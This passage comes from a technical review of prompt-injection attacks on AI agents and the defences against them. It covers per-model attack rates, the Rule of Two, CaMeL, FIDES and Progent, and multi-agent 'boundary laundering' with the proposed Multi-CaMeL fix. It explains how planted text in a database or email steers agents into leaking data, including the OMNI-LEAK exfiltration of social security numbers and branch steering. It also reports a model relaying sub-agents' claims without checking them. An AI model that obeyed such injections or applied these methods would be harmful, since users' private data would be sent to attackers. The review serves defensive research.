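| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% | 0.08% |

The models rank differently from column to column. Mythos 5 is almost as robust as Opus 5 on the benchmark but about eight times easier to hijack in a browser. Sonnet 5 has the weakest benchmark score of the four but the best browser score. A company cannot safely predict how a model will behave in its own system from a result on another kind of task.

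The coding tests were also less adaptive than they appear, because Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, learned on earlier models before Anthropic ran it on the new ones. An attacker trained directly against Opus 5 might succeed more often. In the computer-use tests, Shade did train on the test scenarios. Anthropic has previously offered bounties to people who could break its latest model, but it was still setting up the Opus 5 bounty when it published the system card.

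Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, and *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that it resists injection better than Opus 5. Digital Matters, citing the launch announcement, reports that it ties with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 for the lowest attack success rate of any model tested on a Gray Swan benchmark. Cheaper models are improving too. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work. This matters for teams of agents because developers have an obvious reason to give routine subtasks to a cheap model. Doing so can make a system more vulnerable. In the GPT-5.6 results, attackers were more than twice as likely to break Luna as Sol.

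Developers disclose their results too unevenly to be ranked reliably. VentureBeat compared what they had published by mid-2026 and found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covered injection in one section, which dealt with known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services. OpenAI reported the result as a robustness score, where higher is better, and a buyer could not compare that score with Anthropic's figures for four kinds of task, with and without safeguards.

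### What repetition does to a small rate

An attacker who fails can often try again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The table compares this prediction with the success rates mentioned earlier for Claude Opus 4.5, which The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* also reports.

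| Attempts | Predicted if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63.0% |

A mix of easy and hard cases can produce this gap. If each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in the 63% of cases that are vulnerable and no chance in the other 37%, the average success rate for one attempt is 4.7% (0.63 × 7.5%). After ten attempts, the attacker has succeeded in 34% of all cases. After a hundred, the figure is 63%, because the attacker has succeeded in nearly every vulnerable case. All three results are within half a percentage point of the observed figures.

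Real cases surely don't fall into just two groups, and an attack might succeed on the thousandth attempt in some of the apparently immune 37%. But any mixture of easier and harder cases still puts the result below the prediction for independent attempts.

Anthropic's newer results show the same clustering in a more extreme form. In the computer-use tests, the attacker made 200 attempts against Opus 5 in each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of them succeeded, or about 15 out of 2,800. All the successes came from one scenario, where the attack worked about one time in thirteen. If every attempt had carried the same risk, we would expect successes in about nine scenarios. The 0.54% average therefore greatly understates the risk for a company whose agents do something similar to that one scenario, and it may overstate the risk for other companies.

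The type of environment can matter more than the number of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When the model worked through a graphical interface, an attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. With safeguards, the success rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%.

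Anthropic points out that repeated attempts raise a real attacker's chance of being detected, and that outsiders rarely know the details of the system they are attacking. But an attacker who uses the same model as the target can test injections privately, discard the failures, and plant only the version that worked. The target's owner then sees a single attempt, which is much more likely to succeed than the average one.

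### What happens when many agents are exposed

The same formula applies when one attack reaches many agents. Suppose 50 agents each read planted text, and each has a 2% chance of following it. If their failures are independent, the chance that all of them resist is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, so there is a 64% chance that at least one fails. The 64% is the relevant risk in a system where a single compromised agent can pass instructions to the rest.

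Agents that share a model are unlikely to fail independently. If 50 copies of one model, with the same instructions, read the same page, whatever fools one copy will probably fool many. Take the extreme case in which they all fail or all resist:

| | Independent failures | Identical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of agents compromised | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 64% | 2% |
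| Chance that all 50 fail | practically zero | 2% |

Sharing a model therefore makes breaches rarer but much worse. This helps a company that wants to avoid even a single leak, but hurts one that relies on some agents to notice when others have gone wrong. Real systems fall somewhere between the columns, because model outputs are partly random and agents have different tasks and contexts.

Using models from several developers would weaken the connection but not remove it. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several model families. They caution that participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, which may make attacks look more transferable than they are.

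These calculations also assume that the attack reaches every agent from outside. When one agent can infect another, a failure changes what the next agent reads, and the 2% measured on ordinary outside content may no longer apply. Developers have published much less about this case. Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to review a draft of the card's alignment chapter. Mythos 5 objected that the draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents. Internal reports and preliminary measurements had suggested that Opus 5 can relay sub-agents' claims to users without checking them. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and said it plans to analyse multi-agent settings.

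### Can the model layer be enough?

Some observers think the problem is close to a practical solution. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" and found this more exciting than its scores on other tests (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its title claim on the auto mode result, in which no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios.

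There is a serious case for relying on the model layer. Without added safeguards, the success rate of injection attacks in the browser fell from 31.5% to 3.7% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which Anthropic released about two months apart. Anthropic also gave its test attackers more knowledge and more attempts than most real attackers have. If progress continues at this speed, attackers may find it easier to steal a password than to inject instructions. Other layers also have drawbacks, since every approval step or withheld permission makes an agent less useful.

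But the zero came from the model together with probes and a classifier, while the model alone failed in 11 of the 129 scenarios. Zero failures in a sample also does not show that the true failure rate is zero. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random selection of what browser agents meet, a true failure rate as high as 2.3% would produce no failures about one time in twenty. The selection is not random, because attackers look for situations that the testers did not think of.

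Newer models have not always been more resistant. On the same browser test, attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time against Mythos Preview, according to VentureBeat, but 29.7% of the time against its successor, Mythos 5. Opus 5.5's weakness with pasted text is another case of a newer model doing worse in one respect. A company that removed its other defences because a model tested well would be exposed if the next upgrade did worse.

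OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder notes in the same article. Everything Anthropic has measured is compatible with this, because its tests measure how rare successful attacks have become, while OpenAI was talking about eliminating them. The practical disagreement is over how rare they need to be, which depends on what the agent can do.

A single injection attempt on Opus 5 succeeds 0.2% of the time. At that rate, an injection that agents read 10,000 times succeeds about 20 times. A company with a useful product could tolerate twenty wrong restaurant recommendations and reasonably rely on the model alone to prevent them, but it could not tolerate twenty unauthorised bank transfers or twenty deleted customer databases. Better training can reduce the number of successes from twenty to two, but the damage from each one depends on the tools,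 data and permissions the agent held at the time.

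## The agent layer: limiting what a deceived agent can do

Defences at the agent layer assume that an injection will sometimes fool the model. They limit what its tool calls can do rather than trying to improve its judgement. A banking assistant that obeys a planted instruction to pay a stranger does no damage if the software around it blocks the payment. The difficulty is setting limits that block attacks without also blocking the user's legitimate requests.

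### Least privilege and the Rule of Two

The oldest such limit is least privilege, giving each agent only the tools and data its task needs. Narisetty and colleagues trace the principle to a 1975 paper on computer security by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. An agent's needs change from one request to the next. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) point out that an agent should be able to send email when its user wants to send Alice an update, but the same tool becomes a way to steal data when the user only wants a summary of unread messages. A login cannot capture this difference. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

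A crude solution is to have a model choose the necessary tools before the task starts, and remove the rest. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. The number of successful attacks fell from 152 to 20. But if the user's task involves a payment, the payment tool has to stay, and the attacker can use it too.

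Developers can also restrict combinations of powers. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An email assistant with all three properties could read an injection in a spam message, collect private emails and forward them to the attacker. Removing any one property prevents this attack. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment with no real data, or send messages only to trusted recipients. If a task needs all three, Meta requires supervision, usually by a person who approves the agent's actions.

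The rule is easy to check while designing an agent, but it is coarse. An agent that reads any web page and fills in forms satisfies the rule if it holds no private data, yet an injection could still make it post spam. Meta also treats a new session with an empty context as a fresh start. This assumption fails if the agent reloads a memory file it wrote after reading untrusted text, as the agents in Zha and Wang's tests did. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

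### A check that every action must pass

Even when some tools are withheld, an agent can misuse the rest, so it also needs a reference monitor, a fixed check that every action must pass. James Anderson set out three requirements for such a monitor in a 1972 report for the US Air Force: nothing may bypass it, no attacker may be able to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to verify.

The obvious place for an agent's monitor is between the model and its tools, either in the agent's own software or in a gateway that many agents share. Ordinary code can check a tool call's name and arguments against a rule, which is harder to do with the model's free-text reasoning. The requirement that nothing bypass the monitor is easy to violate in practice. For example, Progent, a monitor that Shi and colleagues built, can run as a separate program between an agent and its external tools. This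 setup requires no change to the agent, but it doesn't check calls to tools built into the agent.

The monitor also needs a rule to enforce, such as the one in Kenneth Biba's 1977 integrity model. In that model, a program that reads untrusted data becomes less trusted itself and can no longer make changes that require a higher level of trust. Under this rule, an agent that has opened a stranger's email cannot pay a bill afterwards.

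Costa and colleagues applied a rule of this kind to an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o. After correcting some scoring errors in the benchmark, they found that no attack had succeeded. But the agent completed only 37.5% of banking tasks, down from 98.8%, and 20.0% of Slack tasks, down from 93.3%. Almost any useful task involves reading something that an outsider could have written, and after reading it the agent could do very little. To avoid this, an agent has to use untrusted data without letting the model that makes the decisions read it.

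### Separating the planner from the reader

In 2023 Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern as a way to do this. One model reads the user's request and chooses which tools to use, but never receives untrusted text. A second model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary code passes the second model's output to its destination without showing it to the first. Peters-Gill and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an agent to find meeting notes and send a summary to an employee. The first model can call for the summary and the message without reading the notes or the summary. An injection in the notes can therefore corrupt the summary but cannot make the agent send a second message.

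Under the Dual LLM pattern, an injection could still corrupt an important value, such as the address a message goes to. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and nine co-authors published in 2025, builds on that pattern and adds protection against such corruption. Its planning model writes the whole plan in advance as a short program in a restricted form of Python, which an interpreter then runs. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it.

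Suppose a user asks the agent to send the project budget to the address in Maria's last email.

1. The planning model sees the request and a description of the tools. It writes four lines of code: fetch the email, extract an address from it, fetch the budget, and send the budget to that address.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and tags it as coming from outside.
3. The interpreter gives the email to the reading model, which returns an address. The address inherits the email's tag.
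4. The interpreter fetches the budget and tags it with the people who may read it.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a small function that receives the proposed call, its arguments and their tags, and either allows or denies the call.

If the email contains an order to delete the user's calendar, the order has no effect because the program has no line that deletes anything. If the email tricks the reading model into returning the attacker's address, the program would send the budget to the attacker, and only the policy can prevent that. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) works through a similar case, in which the injection could not change the subject or body of a message, but the recipient's address came from an untrusted email and kept its untrusted label.

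A policy can use such labels to stop the budget from going to anyone not allowed to read it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with an ordinary sandbox, which restricts a program's access to the system. If the sandbox permits email, an injection can send out sensitive data in a plausible message.

However, Maria's real address and the attacker's carry the same tag because they came from the same email. If the policy does not already list Maria as a permitted reader, it has to block both addresses or ask the user.

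### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to Narisetty and colleagues' summary of its results. No attacks succeeded among the kind it is designed to stop. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance as comparable to an undefended agent's, which is fair for this benchmark.

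AgentDojo suits this design, though, because most of its tasks can be planned from the user's request. By Costa and colleagues' classification, only about a fifth require the agent to look at some data first. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment, using teams in which every agent ran CaMeL. Task completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

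Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a plan too early. An ordinary agent can respond to an unexpected result with another tool call, but a CaMeL agent can only follow paths already in its program. The planning model also needs to know the format of each tool's output in advance, because it writes code to handle results it will never see. Better models anticipate more outcomes, which probably explains the smaller losses, but no model can plan for every result.

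### FIDES: labels on data

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model plan one step at a time. FIDES labels each piece of data with whether outsiders could have influenced it and who may read it. When the agent combines data, FIDES combines the labels. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, the summary is too.

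FIDES checks these labels before each tool call. In the strictest setting, it allows a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced it, and releases information only to people allowed to read it. A developer can loosen these rules for particular tool arguments, for instance by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing a message based on a web search.

When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data under a name and shows the planning model only that name, while trusted results stay visible. The planning model can also ask a separate model without tools a question about the hidden data and restrict the form of the answer. Suppose a user wants the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add it to the calendar. The separate model reads the emails and may answer only yes or no. If the answer is yes, the planning model has the separate model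 extract the details and has them sent to the calendar tool without seeing them itself. An attacker can still change the answer from no to yes, but cannot use it to pass an instruction to the planning model.

Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their tests because few AgentDojo tasks needed them. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o agents completed when not under attack.

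| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The paper emphasises that, when both had checks, FIDES completed on average 8 percentage points more of the tasks than an ordinary agent. But it completed about 34 points fewer than an ordinary agent without checks, which is the comparison that matters to a company deciding whether to add them. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew to 16 points. Both models are now old, and adding checks to current ones would probably reduce task completion less.

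No attack succeeded against FIDES with its checks on, but 21 succeeded with them off, because nothing stopped the planning model from opening the hidden data and continuing with its task. The checks provide the security guarantee, while hiding data helps the agent remain useful under them.

### Progent: rules on each tool call

Progent checks each tool call against rules about tools and their arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. It does not track where data came from. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email. At first, the rules allow the agent only to search for that email. The to-do list asks the agent to summarise recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so a language model proposes rules that allow those steps. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, a narrower rule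 allows posts to that name only. One of the recent messages contains an injection telling the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows this, so Progent blocks the call and returns an error, and the agent finishes the summary.

The model that proposes rules may have read the injection. Progent therefore uses a logic solver, which can prove whether the proposed rules allow anything that the current ones do not. Rules that only narrow the agent's permissions take effect automatically, but rules that allow anything new need approval, so an injection cannot expand the permissions unnoticed.

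On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. In these tests, Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by approving every expansion. The results therefore depended on a language model proposing sensible rules, not on the guarantee against unnoticed expansion. Most of the protection on AgentDojo came from rules that this model wrote before it had read anything untrusted. When the researchers kept those rules fixed, the attack success rate was 2.5%.

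*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes writing rules by hand as error-prone, even with Progent's tools for checking them.

Progent is easier to add to an existing agent than CaMeL or FIDES, which both require a different kind of planner. However, Progent tracks less information. For example, a Progent rule can allow email only to Maria, but it can't check whether the text of the message came from a confidential file. FIDES can check this if the file is labelled correctly.

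Other researchers have found that Progent hampers agents much more than its developers found. Wang and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o mini on tasks that require an agent to act on what it reads, and the agent completed fewer than 30% of them. It took about 21% less time than an undefended agent, but only because it gave up early on many tasks.

Narisetty and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B as the small model in their June 2026 test of Progent. It both ran the agent and wrote the rules. The table shows the attack success rates they measured in each environment, averaged over three runs.

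| Environment | No defence | Progent | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The last column is weak evidence that Progent can withstand an attacker who knows how it works. The single hand-written attack, which targeted the model that writes the rules, did worse on average than the standard attack, probably because its wording was also less likely to persuade the agent. The office tasks don't test the defence, since attacks failed there even without it, and the other two environments had only eight user tasks each. Repeating the same test three times shows only that the result is stable.

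This study did not test the most obvious way around Progent, which is to cause harm using only calls that the rules allow. Shi and colleagues' own adaptive attacks, including an automated one, raised the success rate only slightly, but they were also designed to get the rules expanded.

In the reproduction, Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools on the same principle, and they still describe its resistance to a serious adaptive attacker as unproven.

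### What a working check still allows

A monitor can enforce its rules perfectly and still let harm through. One reason is that it relies on labels someone has to assign. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. Their result of zero therefore shows that FIDES works when the labels are right, but a real company does not know the attacks in advance. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the released version of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

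Pasted text is another likely source of wrong labels. All these designs trust the user's request, so if the user pastes in an email that contains an attacker's instruction, the planner may write that instruction into the plan.

An attacker can also misuse actions that the task requires. If a user asks an agent to book a hotel, a planted description may persuade it to choose the attacker's hotel over a better one. The agent would still be using the right tool and choosing a legitimate option. Shi and colleagues exclude such cases from Progent's scope and removed two of them from their AgentDojo tests. Wang and colleagues tested related attacks that changed a detail such as an account number or a file name but not the choice of tool. Progent gave little protection against these attacks, though it stopped almost all attempts to switch tools.

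CaMeL fixes the possible paths through a task, but untrusted data can still determine which path the agent takes. Suppose the program pays an invoice if a supplier's email says it is overdue, and files it otherwise. A dishonest supplier can trigger the payment by falsely claiming that the invoice is overdue. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. It does not violate control-flow integrity as they define it, because the plan made from the user's request already included the payment.

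The tags can also miss untrusted data's influence on a branch. Suppose a program sets a variable to "no", then changes it to "yes" if an untrusted email contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the second step never runs and the variable keeps its trusted tag, even though its value depends on the email's content. *The LLMbda Calculus* identifies gaps of this kind in CaMeL's interpreter. CaMeL's developers also demonstrated two ways to leak information through it indirectly. FIDES has a similar limitation, since it controls where data goes but not what an observer can infer from the order of the agent's tool calls. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter guarantee, but it would have blocked most useful actions after the agent had read anything confidential.

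Finally, none of these checks ensures that an answer is true. An injection can make the reading model return an empty or false summary, which the agent will deliver through a permitted channel. CaMeL's stated scope excludes this problem. The summary may lead a person to make a bad decision. Another agent may treat the false content as an instruction, which is why CaMeL's guarantee for one agent does not extend to a group.

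### Human approval

Some tasks require untrusted data to trigger consequential actions. A user who wants every meeting request added to their calendar is asking the agent to follow instructions in strangers' emails, within limits. Software cannot always determine which of these actions the user would want, so CaMeL and similar designs prompt the user to decide. Of the 41 defences that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 10 rely on people to write rules in advance or approve actions during the task.

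People would understandably stop reading the approval requests. Suppose an agent asks for approval 20 times a day, and one request in 5,000 results from an attack. On average, the user will see the first malicious request after about 250 days. Until then, careful reading takes time every day and never changes the outcome. The malicious request may also look much like the thousands before it.

There is little evidence that this happens with agents. Costa and colleagues warn of "confirmation fatigue", and Meta gives a user "blindly confirming" a warning as an example of how its own rule can fail, but neither measured how often people do this. Wang and colleagues list people's willingness and ability to intervene as an open problem.

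Shi and colleagues compared careless and careful approval. Attacks on Progent succeeded 1.0% of the time when the approver accepted everything, and 0% when a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion. But they assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow unrestricted money transfers and would reject a malicious address. The 0% therefore shows what attentive people could achieve, but not how long ordinary users would stay attentive.

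The best remedy is probably to ask users for approval less often. In the same tests, only 6% of Progent's rule changes expanded the agent's permissions, so a user would have to consider only those. Users can also set Progent to reject every expansion automatically, or to automatically approve expansions for low-risk tools, such as tools that read only trusted local files. FIDES reduces the need for approval by letting a yes-or-no answer from untrusted data influence an action.

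When the software asks a user to approve an action, it should show the actual recipient, amount or file from the proposed tool call. The agent's description of the action is not a safe basis for approval, because many successful attacks in the March 2026 competition left no trace in the agent's reply to the user. Even with these details, the user may not know whether an unfamiliar account number belongs to their supplier.

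Meta acknowledges that human approval is disruptive or ineffective for agents that work in the background, and is researching whether other AI agents could supervise them instead. A supervising agent would not get tired of reading requests, but an injection might deceive it too.

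## Why individually secured agents can form an insecure system

CaMeL protects an agent by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans its work. For a sub-agent, however, the orchestrator is the user, so the planning model treats everything in the orchestrator's request as trusted. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that an injection can exploit this trust even when every agent in a team runs CaMeL.

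### Where data became an instruction

The multi-agent system had an orchestrator, a database agent that could run queries, and a notification agent that could send emails and Slack messages. All three used GPT-5.2 as both the planning model and the reading model. The user asked the orchestrator to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all the job applicants. An entry planted in the applicant database contained an instruction to send the same information to an outside email address.

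1. The orchestrator's planning model read the user's request and wrote a short program: get the records from the database agent, have the reading model summarise them, and ask the notification agent to send the summary to Julie.
2. The database agent's planning model wrote a program that ran one query. The records came back as a stored value, which neither planning model saw.
3. The orchestrator's reading model summarised the records, and the planted request survived in the summary.
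4. The orchestrator's program pasted the summary into the sentence it sent to the notification agent.
5. The notification agent's planning model read that sentence as its user's request. It wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and then emailed it to the outside address.

The planted entry did not change the plans of the orchestrator or the database agent. CaMeL treats whatever a tool returns as data, and the orchestrator calls other agents as tools, so the entry was harmless when the database agent returned it. It became an instruction when the orchestrator passed it to the notification agent, because agents treat text in requests sent down the hierarchy as instructions.

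Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025) had already described agents as "confused deputies laundering malicious data from other agents". The new finding is that this happens even when each agent has CaMeL's guarantee.

The team ran without security policies. A rule that allowed emails only to colleagues would have stopped this theft, but a rule based on where the address came from might not have, because the notification agent received the address as part of its user's request.

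By the test that Yang and colleagues propose, combining the agents creates this failure. A single CaMeL agent with both the database and messaging tools would plan from the user's request alone, so its planning model would never see the planted entry.

Laundering doesn't require an orchestrator either. *I'll just call you*, Lisichkin's poster for the DEF CON 34 security conference, describes a path between agents in one of Google's public code repositories. One group of agents sorted issues and proposed changes, and an attacker could make them post a comment of the attacker's choosing. Lisichkin saw the danger only after noticing that comments could also start a second automated workflow, which could act on the repository. That workflow checked conditions such as who had posted the comment, and the first agents held highly privileged credentials. The poster presents this as a potential way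 to compromise software and does not report that anyone used it.

### The claim and its proof

Peters-Gill and colleagues study agents arranged in a tree. The user talks only to the agent at the top, and every other agent has one parent, which acts as its user. They define two terms for this setting:

- A control-flow plan is a program, fixed in advance, that determines the choice and order of tool calls for any results the tools might return.
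- An agent or a whole system has control-flow integrity if it stays within a control-flow plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as descriptions of the tools.

In the definition of control-flow integrity, "the user" means someone different at each level. The notification agent's user was the orchestrator, whose request led to the extra email, so the agent kept its control-flow integrity. The system's user was the person who asked for a Slack message. Nothing that person wrote called for an email, so the system failed the definition even though every agent in it satisfied it.

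The general claim is that a hierarchy lacks control-flow integrity whenever it has more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data. This holds even if every agent has the property. The proof relies on an "expressivity assumption" about what agents can do when asked:

- **Part 1.** For every tool an agent has, some request makes the agent call that tool and return the result.
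- **Part 2.** For any two of an agent's tools and any input to the first, some request makes the agent call the first tool with that input and then call the second with an input that depends on the first result. The two tools may be the same, and either may be another agent.

Most useful assistants satisfy both parts, since people routinely ask them to look something up and send it to someone. The "reader" is an agent that has the untrusted tool. It has a parent or a child, because the tree contains more than one agent.

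*If the reader has a child*, then by Part 2, some request makes the reader call the untrusted tool and then send the child an instruction that depends on the result. The child plans from that instruction, so its plan depends on untrusted data.

If the reader has a parent, Part 1 gives an instruction that makes the reader call the tool and return the result. Part 2, applied to the parent, gives a request that makes the parent send the reader that instruction, followed by a second instruction that depends on the result. The reader's second plan therefore depends on untrusted data.

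The case with a parent covers a team as small as an orchestrator and one browsing agent. On the first call, the browsing agent safely handles a web page as data. On the second, it receives text from the same page as an instruction from its parent. The job applicant example also fits this case because the database agent has a parent but no child. In that example, the orchestrator passed the data to a different sub-agent, but the proof has to reuse the agent that read the data because there may not be another sub-agent.

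The published proof is missing a small step. It identifies a request to some agent in the tree, but the definition concerns the request that a person makes at the top. Because Part 2 allows any input to the first tool, for each parent some request makes it pass the required instruction to its child. Repeating this argument up the tree leads to a request from the user, which fills the gap.

### Which requests and attacks the proof covers

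The proof shows that every such system has at least one unsafe request, but not that most requests are unsafe or that an attacker can get a user to make an unsafe one. If a user asks which department Mark works in, for example, the agents only have to pass the answer up the tree, and none of them needs to put it into a new request.

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack on a team with the same three roles but without CaMeL. The company's database had a public table and a private one containing social security numbers, and the database agent could open the private table only when working for a privileged user. The attacker planted text in the public table. When a privileged user later asked an ordinary question, that text caused the database agent to fetch the social security numbers and get the orchestrator to have the notification agent email them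 out. Access control worked as designed but did not stop the leak, because the user was allowed to see the data.

Naik and colleagues ran this attack 3,000 times against each of five models. GPT-4.1 mini leaked the numbers about once every four to nine questions, depending on the size of the database and how much the attacker knew about it. OpenAI's o4-mini leaked them once in all 3,000 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did.

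Peters-Gill and colleagues protected each agent in this team with CaMeL, and the attack failed in all five of their trials. Five trials are weak evidence, because an attack that works 45% of the time would fail five times in a row about one time in twenty. CaMeL's design is a better reason for confidence, because the attack needs the database agent to run a query that nobody requested, and CaMeL prevents exactly that. Individual protection therefore stops attacks that must take over the agent that first reads the planted text, but not attacks that take effect when a later agent receives it.

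Naik and colleagues also ran similar attacks on the database agent alone and behind an orchestrator, a comparison that most multi-agent studies lack. In both cases the goal was to copy private data into the public table. With GPT-4.1, the orchestrator made leaks roughly three to five times as frequent. Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked as a single agent but sometimes did behind an orchestrator, about once in 78 questions on the smallest database. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked slightly less often behind the orchestrator, so testing an agent alone could either underestimate or overestimate how often the multi-agent system leaked.

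A robust orchestrator also did not make up for a weak sub-agent. When Claude Sonnet 4 directed agents running on GPT-4.1 mini, the original email attack worked about once every six to sixteen questions. The weaker model had reworded the planted instruction, which hid its purpose from the stronger model.

The proof also depends on its assumption, which a designer can choose to violate. If parents may send only requests from a fixed list, or may not include tool results in their requests, Part 2 is false and the claim no longer applies. The result therefore rules out secure teams only when their agents can send one another any message.

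### Multi-CaMeL: one channel for instructions, another for data

Multi-CaMeL, the solution Peters-Gill and colleagues propose, stops agents from putting tool results into their requests. A parent agent calls a child with a message in ordinary language and a set of named values. The child's planning model reads only the message. The program it writes can fetch a value by name while running, just as it would fetch a tool result.

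In the job applicant example, the orchestrator would tell the notification agent to send the supplied text to Julie on Slack, and would pass the summary separately as a value. The notification agent's planning model would write a program that fetches the text and sends it. Julie might receive a summary with an odd request in it, but no email would go out. This applies the idea behind parameterised SQL queries to requests between agents.

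Instructing the orchestrator to use the right channel would not guarantee anything, because its planning model could still write a program that pastes the summary into the message. CaMeL's interpreter, which runs that program, therefore enforces two additional rules:

- The message must not depend on any tool's output.
- A value keeps its provenance and access labels when it passes to another agent.

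The first rule is enough for control-flow integrity across the whole tree. The user's request determines the top agent's plan, including the messages it can send. Those messages determine the children's plans, and so on down. In principle, one could replace every call to an agent with that agent's plan and obtain a single program for the entire system before any tool had returned anything. The second rule lets security policies work across agents, so a policy on outgoing email can use a label attached to the data three agents earlier.

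Branch steering remains possible, because a tool result may still decide which of two prewritten messages a child agent receives. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identified the problem and demonstrated it on agents that operate a computer screen, where a fake button could make an agent take a dangerous branch that its plan allowed. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes also limiting in advance what each branch can do, for instance by fixing which websites it may contact. An attacker could still choose the branch, but each branch could do less harm.

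A stronger property would rule out steering altogether. *The LLMbda Calculus* defines a form of noninterference under which changing the untrusted input cannot change the probabilities of what the system does or outputs, except by affecting whether it finishes. A computer-checked proof shows that every program in the paper's language has this property unless it explicitly reclassifies data. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in the language resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL does without its policies. The test involved only one agent, so the effect on a team's performance is unknown.

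Multi-CaMeL also inherits the gaps in CaMeL's tracking of indirect influence, so the current software might allow a message that the first rule should block. The damage is probably limited, because an attacker who uses such a gap would normally choose between texts that the planning model wrote rather than insert new text. The proof's restriction to trees is more serious. It excludes agents that message one another freely, write to shared files or take part in loops, and injections in earlier studies spread by several of these routes.

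### Results on MultiAgentDojo

To measure security, Peters-Gill and colleagues turned AgentDojo into a multi-agent benchmark called MultiAgentDojo. They divided the tools in each of its four environments among two to four sub-agents and put an orchestrator in charge. For example, they split the office tools among an email agent, a calendar agent and a file agent. Without attacks or CaMeL, each model's task completion rate was within roughly five percentage points of its rate on the original benchmark.

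The researchers paired every user task with every attack goal in the same environment, which gave 949 attacked tasks, and ran these for each model and setting. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
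| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
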